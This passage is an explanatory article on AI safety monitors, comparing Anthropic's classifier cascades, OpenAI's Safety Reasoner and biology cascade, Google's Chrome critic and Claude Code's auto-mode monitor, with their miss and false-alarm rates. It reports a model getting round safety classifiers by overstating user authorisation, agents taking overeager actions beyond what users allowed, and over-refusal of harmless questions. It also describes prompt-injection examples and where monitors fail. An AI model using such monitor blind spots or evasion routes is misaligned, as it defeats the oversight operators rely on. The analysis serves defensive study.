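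The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate monitors did. The second stage can correct many of these false alarms, but the probe still contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues report compute relative to the rebuilt 2025 system. The vulnerability rates are per 1,000 attempts.

| System | Compute | Vulnerabilities found | Vulnerability rate | Refusals in real traffic |
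|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One monitor for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate monitors | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and monitor together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and its first stage uses almost no compute, so the cascade formula gives a compute use of about 0.055. The earlier cascade used 0.433, which is 7.9 times as much and matches the table. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what its Claude Opus 4 model uses.

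The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on its scores. It ran on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated queries, so the system flagged 0.05% of all queries.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. The final system's refusal rate is higher than the earlier cascade's 0.036%, so it is not the best on every measure. The shadow deployment can't provide a miss rate because nobody knows how many violations the traffic contained.

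The evidence on attacks is weaker than it looks in the table. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the 2025 system's rate, the 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If the final system were no better than the 2025 one, they would find at most one about 15% of the time.

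The evidence for an improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are taken together, since all of them read the message along with the reply. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The improvement is also more likely to be real because the last two systems faced a harder test, in which Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with scoring guides.

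Paid volunteers may not be the most capable attackers, however. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal bypasses for the cascade of two separate monitors.

### Why the older system has two refusal rates

The 2025 system's refusal rate appears as 0.38% in some places and 0.073% in others. These figures come from different versions of the system and measure different things:

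| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| System | Original from January 2025 | Version rebuilt for the comparison |
| Policy | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What it measures | Additional refusals compared with Claude alone | Share of queries that the system refused |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | First week in production |
| Threshold | Up to 0.5% more false alarms on multi-turn test chats, and up to 5% on two other measures | 0.1% refusals on test chats |

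The rebuilt version had the broader policy but the lower refusal rate, probably because its limit on refusals was stricter. Sharma and colleagues had also tried their improved method with the prototype's broader policy, and that version refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusal rates are also higher when counted by conversation than by query.

Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the rebuilt system's rate of 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The second comparison is fairer, although its two rates also come from different periods and main agents.

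### Stricter monitors on newer models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with monitors for a much broader policy, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a monitor flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic considers this much better for users than a refusal. It also makes false alarms less disruptive.

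Anthropic set the monitors to be cautious and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. It reported switching models in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could still be far more often than in the shadow deployment. At a flag rate of 0.05% per query, only about 1% of 20-query sessions would contain a flag.

Some false alarms were hard to defend. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its journalist asked "What is protein?" and was switched to the older model, though the same question soon worked normally. Professional users may have encountered the monitors more often than average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, which covers economically useful work. Developers who connected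 their own software to the model got a refusal instead, unless they had turned on the switch to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic adjusted the monitors several times that summer. Access to Fable 5 was suspended for a time, and a reported bypass had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new monitor, which blocked this bypass in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the known bypass, and the monitor could do much worse against a new method.

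In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept them for areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It is hard to judge how much this reduced protection without miss rates from before and after the change.

Claude Opus 5, also released that summer, uses the same basic design as the January paper. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the main agent's activations on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second model, which judges the input and output. The check covers everything the main agent reads, including files and search results, so an attached document can set off the monitor even when the user's question is harmless. Biology questions no longer go to an older model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field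 than Fable 5.

A chatbot, like its users, can get around a monitor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A monitor that reads the whole exchange could compare such a claim with what the user wrote.

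### Checks after the reply

Anthropic also has Claude assess conversations after it has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a short instruction after each reply. Claude then reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. As with LaMDA's safety ratings, this takes little extra computation.

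On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted monitor considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the flag rate in the shadow deployment, but here a flag only helps decide what to review. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so harmful conversations that both overlooked don't count as misses. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped improve the other monitors.

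From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's monitors for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that later review depends on, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

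Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those 11 months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests, which left 62. This suggests little serious misuse took place, but the search relied on one prompted monitor, and Constantin gives no miss rate for it.

A simple safeguard against such gaps would be to test every channel daily with a message that the monitor should always flag, and to alert an engineer if it doesn't.

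## OpenAI's monitor that reads its policy at runtime

Safety Reasoner, an OpenAI monitor, takes a policy and the content to check as input. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then returns a label such as "violates" or "safe". An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas Anthropic's monitors learn their rules from examples and need retraining when the rules change.

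Safety Reasoner is an internal tool, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that work the same way and that anyone can download, run and modify. The models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, are named for their approximate size in billions of parameters.

### Inferring a rule or reading it

A conventional safety classifier is trained to reproduce the labels people gave to thousands of safe and unsafe examples, without being given the policy itself. It learns to flag what the unsafe examples have in common, which may not be what the policy prohibits. For example, if a video game forum bans posts that explain how to cheat, and most of the unsafe examples name the same cheating tool, the classifier may learn to flag any post that names the tool, including one from a player complaining about cheats.

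Many downloadable guard models come with preset rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes Meta's Llama Guard and Roblox's RoGuard in this group because they have built-in definitions of unsafe content and a fixed list of categories. A forum's rule about cheating may not match any of those categories.

Llama Guard is less different than this suggests, because its categories are also part of its prompt and a developer can edit them. But its training examples were labeled according to Meta's own categories, and what the model learned from those labels can interfere with how it applies an edited definition.

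### Rewarding the right label

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it a text to copy. The model received a policy and some content, reasoned about them and chose a label. It earned a reward when the label matched the judgment of human experts, which made the reasoning behind matching labels more likely. If the training includes policies that treat the same content differently, the model can't succeed just by memorising what usually counts as unsafe.

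The experts' judgments also limit what this training can achieve. When a policy is vague and experts disagree, as the medical students did when they labelled AMIE's replies, the model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the labels.

The developer can read the monitor's reasoning to help find out why it flagged something, but the reasoning can be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company didn't directly train these models' reasoning, so it can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

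A moderator may accept a wrong label because the monitor's explanation is fluent. OpenAI recommends considering an output format in which the monitor names the rule it applied, and this provides a partial safeguard. Software can then check that the rule exists, but a person still has to judge whether it fits the case.

### One message under two wordings

OpenAI recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few short examples close to the boundary. A very short policy for the pharmacy's chatbot, without the examples, might look like this:

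- Instructions: return 1 if the reply violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't.
- Definition: a dose is an amount of medicine to take at one time or in one day.
- Violates (1): the reply states a dose.
- Safe (0): the reply refers the user to a pharmacist.

The user asks whether she can double her sleeping tablets tonight. The main agent drafts the reply, "The leaflet says adults should take no more than one tablet a night." This states a dose, so the correct label is 1 and the software blocks the reply.

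Now suppose the pharmacy changes the third line to "the reply recommends a dose based on what the user has said about herself". The draft only repeats what is printed in the leaflet, so the correct label becomes 0. The new wording also changes the result for some other replies:

| Draft reply | "States a dose" | "Recommends a dose based on what the user has said about herself" |
|---|---|---|
| "The leaflet says adults should take no more than one tablet a night." | 1 | 0 |
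| "You've doubled them before without any trouble, so it should be fine tonight." | 0, if read literally | 1 |
| "Most adults take one a night, but please ask the pharmacist." | Both 1 and 0 apply | 0 |

The first wording blocks a harmless quotation and allows the most dangerous reply, which contains no number. It is also unclear about the third reply, which states a dose and refers the user to a pharmacist. OpenAI advises policy writers to say which rule takes priority in such conflicts and to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", which leave the monitor to decide what the exceptions are.

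To make the same change with a conventional classifier, the pharmacy would have to relabel every training example that quotes a leaflet and then retrain. Editing one sentence is much faster, but an edit meant to reduce false alarms could let through a new kind of violation the same day. OpenAI suggests testing a new policy on sample content before using it. The sample should include clear violations as well as the cases that prompted the edit.

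A monitor that returns only a label doesn't give the operator a threshold to adjust. The operator could ask it to state its confidence, but that worked badly in Apple's experiments. Another option is to define levels of severity and choose the level at which to intervene. OpenAI's sample policy for spam has four levels, from acceptable messages to fraud. Some of these levels describe how certain the monitor is, and the highest describes how serious the spam is, so a real policy would be better if it separated the two.

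### Getting every label right

OpenAI tested several models by giving them more than one policy at a time. It counted an answer as correct only if its label for every policy matched the reference label.

| Model | Share of test inputs with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% |
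| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The last two are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard.

Even Safety Reasoner failed on almost half the inputs, but an input counts as correct only if the model gets the label for every policy right. If a monitor labels each policy correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all k labels right with probability aᵏ. A result of 52.2% would therefore mean about 94% accuracy on each policy if there were ten policies, or about 88% if there were five. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used or how many of the errors were misses, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well one would protect users.

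Training for the task raised the larger model's result by 13.8 percentage points and the smaller one's by 11.5. Both then did at least as well as GPT-5 prompted to act as a monitor, although the smaller model's lead of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

Some of the advantage over GPT-5 may come from training the models on how OpenAI's experts interpret its policies. OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On a dataset OpenAI released in 2022, with policies based on its internal ones, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% and GPT-5 scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked an open-source chatbot, GPT-5 scored 81.0% and the gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 79.3% and 79.9%. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models still did better on ToxicChat than the models OpenAI had started from, so at least some of what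 they learned carries over.

OpenAI has observed that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one when a risk is complex and accuracy matters most. A monitor that reads its policy is more useful when a rule is new or changes often, or when there are too few examples to train on.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. Chatbots have similar trouble with long lists of instructions. An operator with ten policies could run the monitor once for each policy, but that costs much more.

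The content being checked might also contain instructions to the monitor, such as an order to label it safe. In the usual setup, the policy goes in the system message, which should take priority, and the content goes in the user message. In an OpenAI test, the system message told the models not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user message tried to make them say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%. Both did worse than the models they were based on.

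OpenAI considers this weakness less important because it doesn't recommend these models for talking to users. But the text the models check often comes from users, including some who want to get past the monitor. The test used chat rather than policy labelling, so it doesn't show how often an attack would change a label. An operator should measure this rate before relying on the models.

### Two stages for biology

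Reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. At that level, if the main agent used all the rest, the monitor would add 19% to the main agent's compute, less than the 23.7% that Anthropic's first monitors added to the cost of running Claude. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in real use.

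To limit the cost, OpenAI uses a cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the one for biology. The system scans the user's messages, the main agent's calls to external tools and its final output:

1. A small, fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there.
2. If it is, a reasoning monitor compares the reply with a list of categories and decides which one it belongs to, if any.
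3. The software shows the reply or blocks it, depending on the category.

The list has three main categories. Weaponization covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as hiding an order for dangerous DNA from the companies that screen for it. High-risk dual use covers practical help with modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, which could aid vaccine research or weapons development. Low-risk dual use covers general scientific explanations.

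If a student asks how vaccines work, the first stage passes the conversation to the reasoning monitor because the topic is biology. The monitor should then classify the answer as low-risk, and the student gets the answer. If a researcher wants help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, the answer may be high-risk even though the purpose is legitimate. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted organisations access to some of these answers.

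The first stage looks only for the topic, so an attacker has to hide the topic as well as the intention. But every harmless biology question also goes to the second stage, which uses more compute.

For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI added probes to the two larger versions of the model. Some probes help detect the topic, and a flag from either a probe or the older classifier starts the second stage. In higher-risk uses, other probes detect signs that the main agent is about to write something harmful. The software then pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and resumes the stream if it isn't. Each model needs its own probes because activation patterns differ between models.

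OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the model released in September 2026.

### What the recall figures measure

The figures that OpenAI reports for biology come from different tests:

| Main agent | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Topic classifier | 96.0% | Conversations about biology and other subjects |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Attacks that an earlier version had missed, and cases on the border between high and low risk |
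| GPT-5.6 | Both stages, on prompts | 87.7% | Borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples |
| GPT-5.6 | Both stages, on replies | 89.7% | The same mixture |
| GPT-5.6 | Both stages, overall | 94.8% | The same mixture |

The GPT-5 figures date from the release of ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could act for the user. OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 and didn't test them again. If both rates held for the same dangerous conversations and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch 80.4% of those conversations (0.960 × 0.838). The real figure could be higher, since a request for help with a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about gardening.

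The reasoning monitor's recall was about 80% in an older test and 94.8% in one a year later. These figures can't be compared directly because the older test deliberately included attacks that had already worked, while the newer one has a broader mixture. OpenAI itself describes the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.6 as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5.

The overall figure for GPT-5.6 also suggests that the checks on prompts and replies tend to miss the same cases. This assumes that "overall" counts a case as caught if the system flagged the prompt, the reply or both, which OpenAI's definition isn't precise enough to confirm. The prompt check missed 12.3% of cases and the reply check missed 10.3%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss only 1.3% of cases, but the system missed 5.2%, about four times as many. For cybersecurity, where overall recall was 80.6%, the same calculation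 predicts 5.1% misses, but the system missed 19.4%. A second check by the same system therefore helps less than the separate rates suggest, probably because some cases are hard to recognise in both the prompt and the reply.

The reasoning monitor for GPT-5 had high recall but also raised many false alarms. On a difficult test set, its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. If half of the test examples were violations, it flagged 46% of the acceptable ones. That share should be much lower for ordinary biology questions. OpenAI accepted the lower precision to catch more of the dangerous conversations.

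### Attacks and outside tests

The monitor is mainly useful for catching the main agent's mistakes. Before GPT-5's release, 19 biologists with PhDs spent about 380 hours looking for ways around its safeguards. According to OpenAI, they reported 46 possible methods. Three produced information specific enough to be useful for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a method that got past every layer of safeguards. The institute had access to the monitor's policy and reasoning, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI was fixing this weakness when it published the results.

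For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that determined experts could make the main agent give forbidden biological help, but the reasoning monitor detected the high-priority attacks. OpenAI used the findings to check the safeguards before launch, and the final system blocked every severe attack that testers had found and OpenAI had verified. Like Anthropic's figure for the Fable 5 bypass, this result covers only known attacks.

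SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where a monitor compensated for a weakness in the main agent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the model would help people evade screening for dangerous DNA. An early version rarely refused when the system's biological classifiers were turned off, but every version with the full production safeguards refused consistently. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

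Another SecureBio test gave less reassuring results. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the largest version of GPT-5.6. These rates count refusals by the main agent as well as blocks. SecureBio may disagree with OpenAI about which requests to refuse, so the answers that got through didn't necessarily violate OpenAI's policy. The 66.2% is far below the monitor's 94.8% recall on OpenAI's own examples, so such figures depend heavily on who chooses the test cases.

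OpenAI trains the main agent's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less alike. This should help the monitor catch attacks that fool the main agent, though OpenAI gives no measure of how well this works.

### Checking after the user has the reply

A reasoning monitor may need several seconds, which users notice. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the main agent replies without waiting for the verdict. The monitor can then take longer and read the complete text. If it finds a violation, OpenAI can still intervene, but the user may already have read or copied the reply.

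How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, so it worries less about a single reply getting through. Suppose a late check catches 80% of dangerous replies, and OpenAI bans the account at the first detection. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting five such replies without detection would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But an attacker who finds a way to fool the monitor can reuse it, so the errors would be far from independent and the chance could be close to 100%.

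Checking a reply after it is delivered is much less suitable when a single reply, such as instructions for a suicide method, can do serious harm. ChatGPT can also alert parents after a conversation, but these alerts are meant to bring in help and don't replace blocking the reply. OpenAI lists self-harm among the subjects that Safety Reasoner reviews, but doesn't say which subjects it reviews after delivery.

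When other companies' software uses GPT-5, OpenAI may hold back replies to users it has already flagged until the check is complete. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the main agent writes and interrupt the reply if necessary. Most users then don't have to wait, but someone who hasn't been flagged before may receive part of a reply that breaks the policy.

The problem is greater when the main agent can take actions. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a separate asynchronous monitor that looks for actions outside the user's instructions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. It reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions, and it can pause or end the conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to continue.

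OpenAI warns that this monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. If the monitor needs five seconds and the agent takes one action per second, the agent can take several more actions before the pause. Some requests from developers' software lack the identifiers needed to connect them to a conversation. The monitor can still send an alert about these requests, but it can't automatically pause the agent.

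## Limiting what the monitor sees in assistants that act

An assistant that acts for a user has to read text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and files. Some of that text may be aimed at the assistant. A product review could contain an instruction to send the user's details to some address, and the assistant may obey it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant directly.

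A monitor that reads the same review is exposed to the same instruction. Even if the text doesn't address the monitor, it can give a false reason for the action, such as that the shop requires the details. The main agent can also mislead the monitor without any attacker, by writing that the user has already agreed to something. Some designers therefore withhold part of what the main agent reads and writes from the monitor, and have it compare the proposed action with the user's request. Anthropic instead showed its weapons monitors more text, and they now read the message and the reply together for context.

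### Google's critic in Chrome

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, which monitors the Gemini agent in Google's Chrome browser. The main agent, or planner, reads the page and chooses the next step, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. The critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, then decides whether the step serves the user's stated goal before the browser carries it out.

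The critic receives only metadata about the action, a description of the step without the page's unfiltered content. Parker doesn't list what the description includes, so it is hard to tell how much the critic can work out about what a button does, for example. He accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler.

If the action doesn't fit the goal, the critic vetoes it and sends the planner feedback to use in a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. The critic can't choose actions, so an attacker who misled it would still need the planner to propose the harmful step.

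Several other safeguards don't depend on this check. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant before the planner may open it. Chrome prompts the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent should also pause before a purchase. A separate classifier does read every page, because it looks for planted instructions.

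Google launched the agent's "auto browse" feature in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In August, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) also described the critic as restricted to metadata. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so Google's case for the critic is based on its design.

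### Booking a ticket

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Book me one ticket for Friday's concert at the Town Hall." The planner opens the hall's website, where an attacker has written in a comment that buyers must first confirm their identity by entering a passport number on another site. The planner mistakes this for part of the booking and proposes to enter the number there.

The critic receives the user's request for a concert ticket and a proposal to send a passport number to a site the user never mentioned, so it should veto the action. Reading the comment as well would have given it a reason to approve.

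Now suppose the website has no such comment but carries a genuine notice that Friday's concert has moved to the Grand Theatre, which sells its own tickets. The planner proposes to buy one there. The critic sees only a request for the Town Hall and a proposed purchase from the Grand Theatre, so it may well veto this too. That veto would be a false alarm, because the notice that justifies the purchase is on the page the critic can't read.

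In both cases the action departs from the request, and only text on the page explains why. A monitor that read the page would have to decide whether the explanation was genuine, the same decision the planner got wrong in the passport case.

The false alarm is easy to fix if the user is nearby. The planner can ask whether the new venue is all right, and the answer becomes part of the user's instructions, which the critic can take into account. The false alarm does more harm if the user has left the assistant to work overnight and the concert sells out by morning.

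A narrow view can also cause the critic to miss a mistake. If the planner confuses Saturday's ticket with Friday's and the action is described only as adding one ticket to the basket, the critic can't detect the error. The user might still notice it when Chrome displays a confirmation prompt before payment.

### What Claude Code's monitor reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before most such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a monitor decides on most of these requests instead of the user.

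At launch the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt of rules and exceptions. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. The main agent is also a Claude model, so the two may share errors that limiting what the monitor sees can't prevent.

File reads and edits to files inside the project mostly skip the monitor, since the user can review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer generally go to the monitor before they run.

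Claude Code shows the monitor the user's messages and the exact commands the agent has issued. It removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, including file and web page contents. The current version also leaves out read-only lookups and adds CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user "implicitly approved" an action. Removing the results keeps planted instructions away from the monitor. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file tells the agent to send a list of secrets to a web address "for validation". The monitor never reads that file, but the agent's command to send secrets to an outside address is enough to justify a block.

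The main agent still reads the results, so a separate scanner checks them first and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

Relying on the user's messages causes a problem when the main agent gives part of a task to another agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised to the monitor. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but a flag then only adds a warning to the results.

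Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the monitor also read the explanations and results, it did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison.

When the monitor blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the decision. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. If the monitor returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

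### Error rates and the data behind them

The monitor is a cascade that uses the same model in both stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage has it reason in writing about the same material. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of data:

| Data | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
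|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also causes most of the misses. Of every 100 overeager actions, the first stage lets about 7 through, and the second clears another 10 that the first had flagged.

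The 17% is nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the monitor may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had enough context and recognised the danger, but accepted too weak an approval. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code. The monitor saw this request and wrongly took it as permission to overwrite the code's history. Under the current rules, an approval must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so telling Claude it may overwrite history isn't enough unless the user also says where.

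The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to single actions. If errors were independent, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. It treats this as evidence that the monitor is effective, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

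### Adding facts from trusted sources

The restricted view leaves the monitor without some facts it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and Claude looks through a list and tries to cancel job abc123. The monitor can't tell whether Claude found that name in the list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions.

Claude can sometimes supply the missing fact in the action itself. If it tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the monitor can't find where the variable was set, the monitor blocks the command. Claude can then retry with the folder's full path. The path identifies the folder, but the monitor still has to decide whether the user wanted it deleted.

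Other missing facts cause the monitor to overlook harmful actions. Publishing confidential code is much more serious if the repository where it is stored is public. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the monitor treats a repository as private unless its name and host suggest otherwise or the monitor has read evidence that it is public. If Claude runs a command to check, the monitor doesn't see the answer, because Claude Code normally withholds the command's output from it. The monitor would see a message from the user saying that the repository is public.

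Anthropic gave the monitor more context in a revision described in August 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that got through. Anthropic responded mainly by adding information about the repository's visibility, the state of the user's work and the rules for handling data. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the monitor the result.

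Apollo then tested the revised monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% before, these changes would bring the rate to 7.8%:

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078

This is close to the overall result, in which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. It also doesn't report a false alarm rate for the revised monitor, so part of the improvement could have come from blocking more of everything, including harmless activity.

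More context helped here, although it had made the monitor worse in the earlier comparison. A likely explanation is that the new facts came from software checks, while the earlier explanations and command results included the agent's own arguments and text from strangers. Anthropic applies a similar distinction to settings. Users and administrators can list the websites and storage locations they trust, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could grant itself permissions.

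Anthropic has also limited what the monitor may approve. Fixed rules set by the user or an administrator can block an action before it reaches the monitor. The monitor's own instructions now contain "hard denies", which the user's approval can't override. By default, these include sending code or secrets to outsiders. This addresses the monitor's tendency to interpret approvals too broadly, but a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A monitor with a restricted view can still make mistakes under attack, because the proposed action is itself text from the main agent.

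### Comparisons with people and with a wider view

How much a 17% miss rate matters depends on what the monitor replaces. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People guarding their own files might do better, since a mistake in the test environment couldn't harm the testers' own projects.

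Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the monitor may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI gives its monitor a wider view. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's manual for its programming assistant Codex, describes a monitor that normally reads the results of commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The monitor can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. In the case of job abc123, it could check whether the name was in the list the agent had read. After a refusal, the agent receives the monitor's reasons and must find a safer alternative or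 ask the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, caught 90.3% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for Anthropic's auto mode. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because OpenAI's examples were synthetic while Anthropic's came from real sessions, and either set could be harder. OpenAI's monitor also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, or 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering with data. It approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace.

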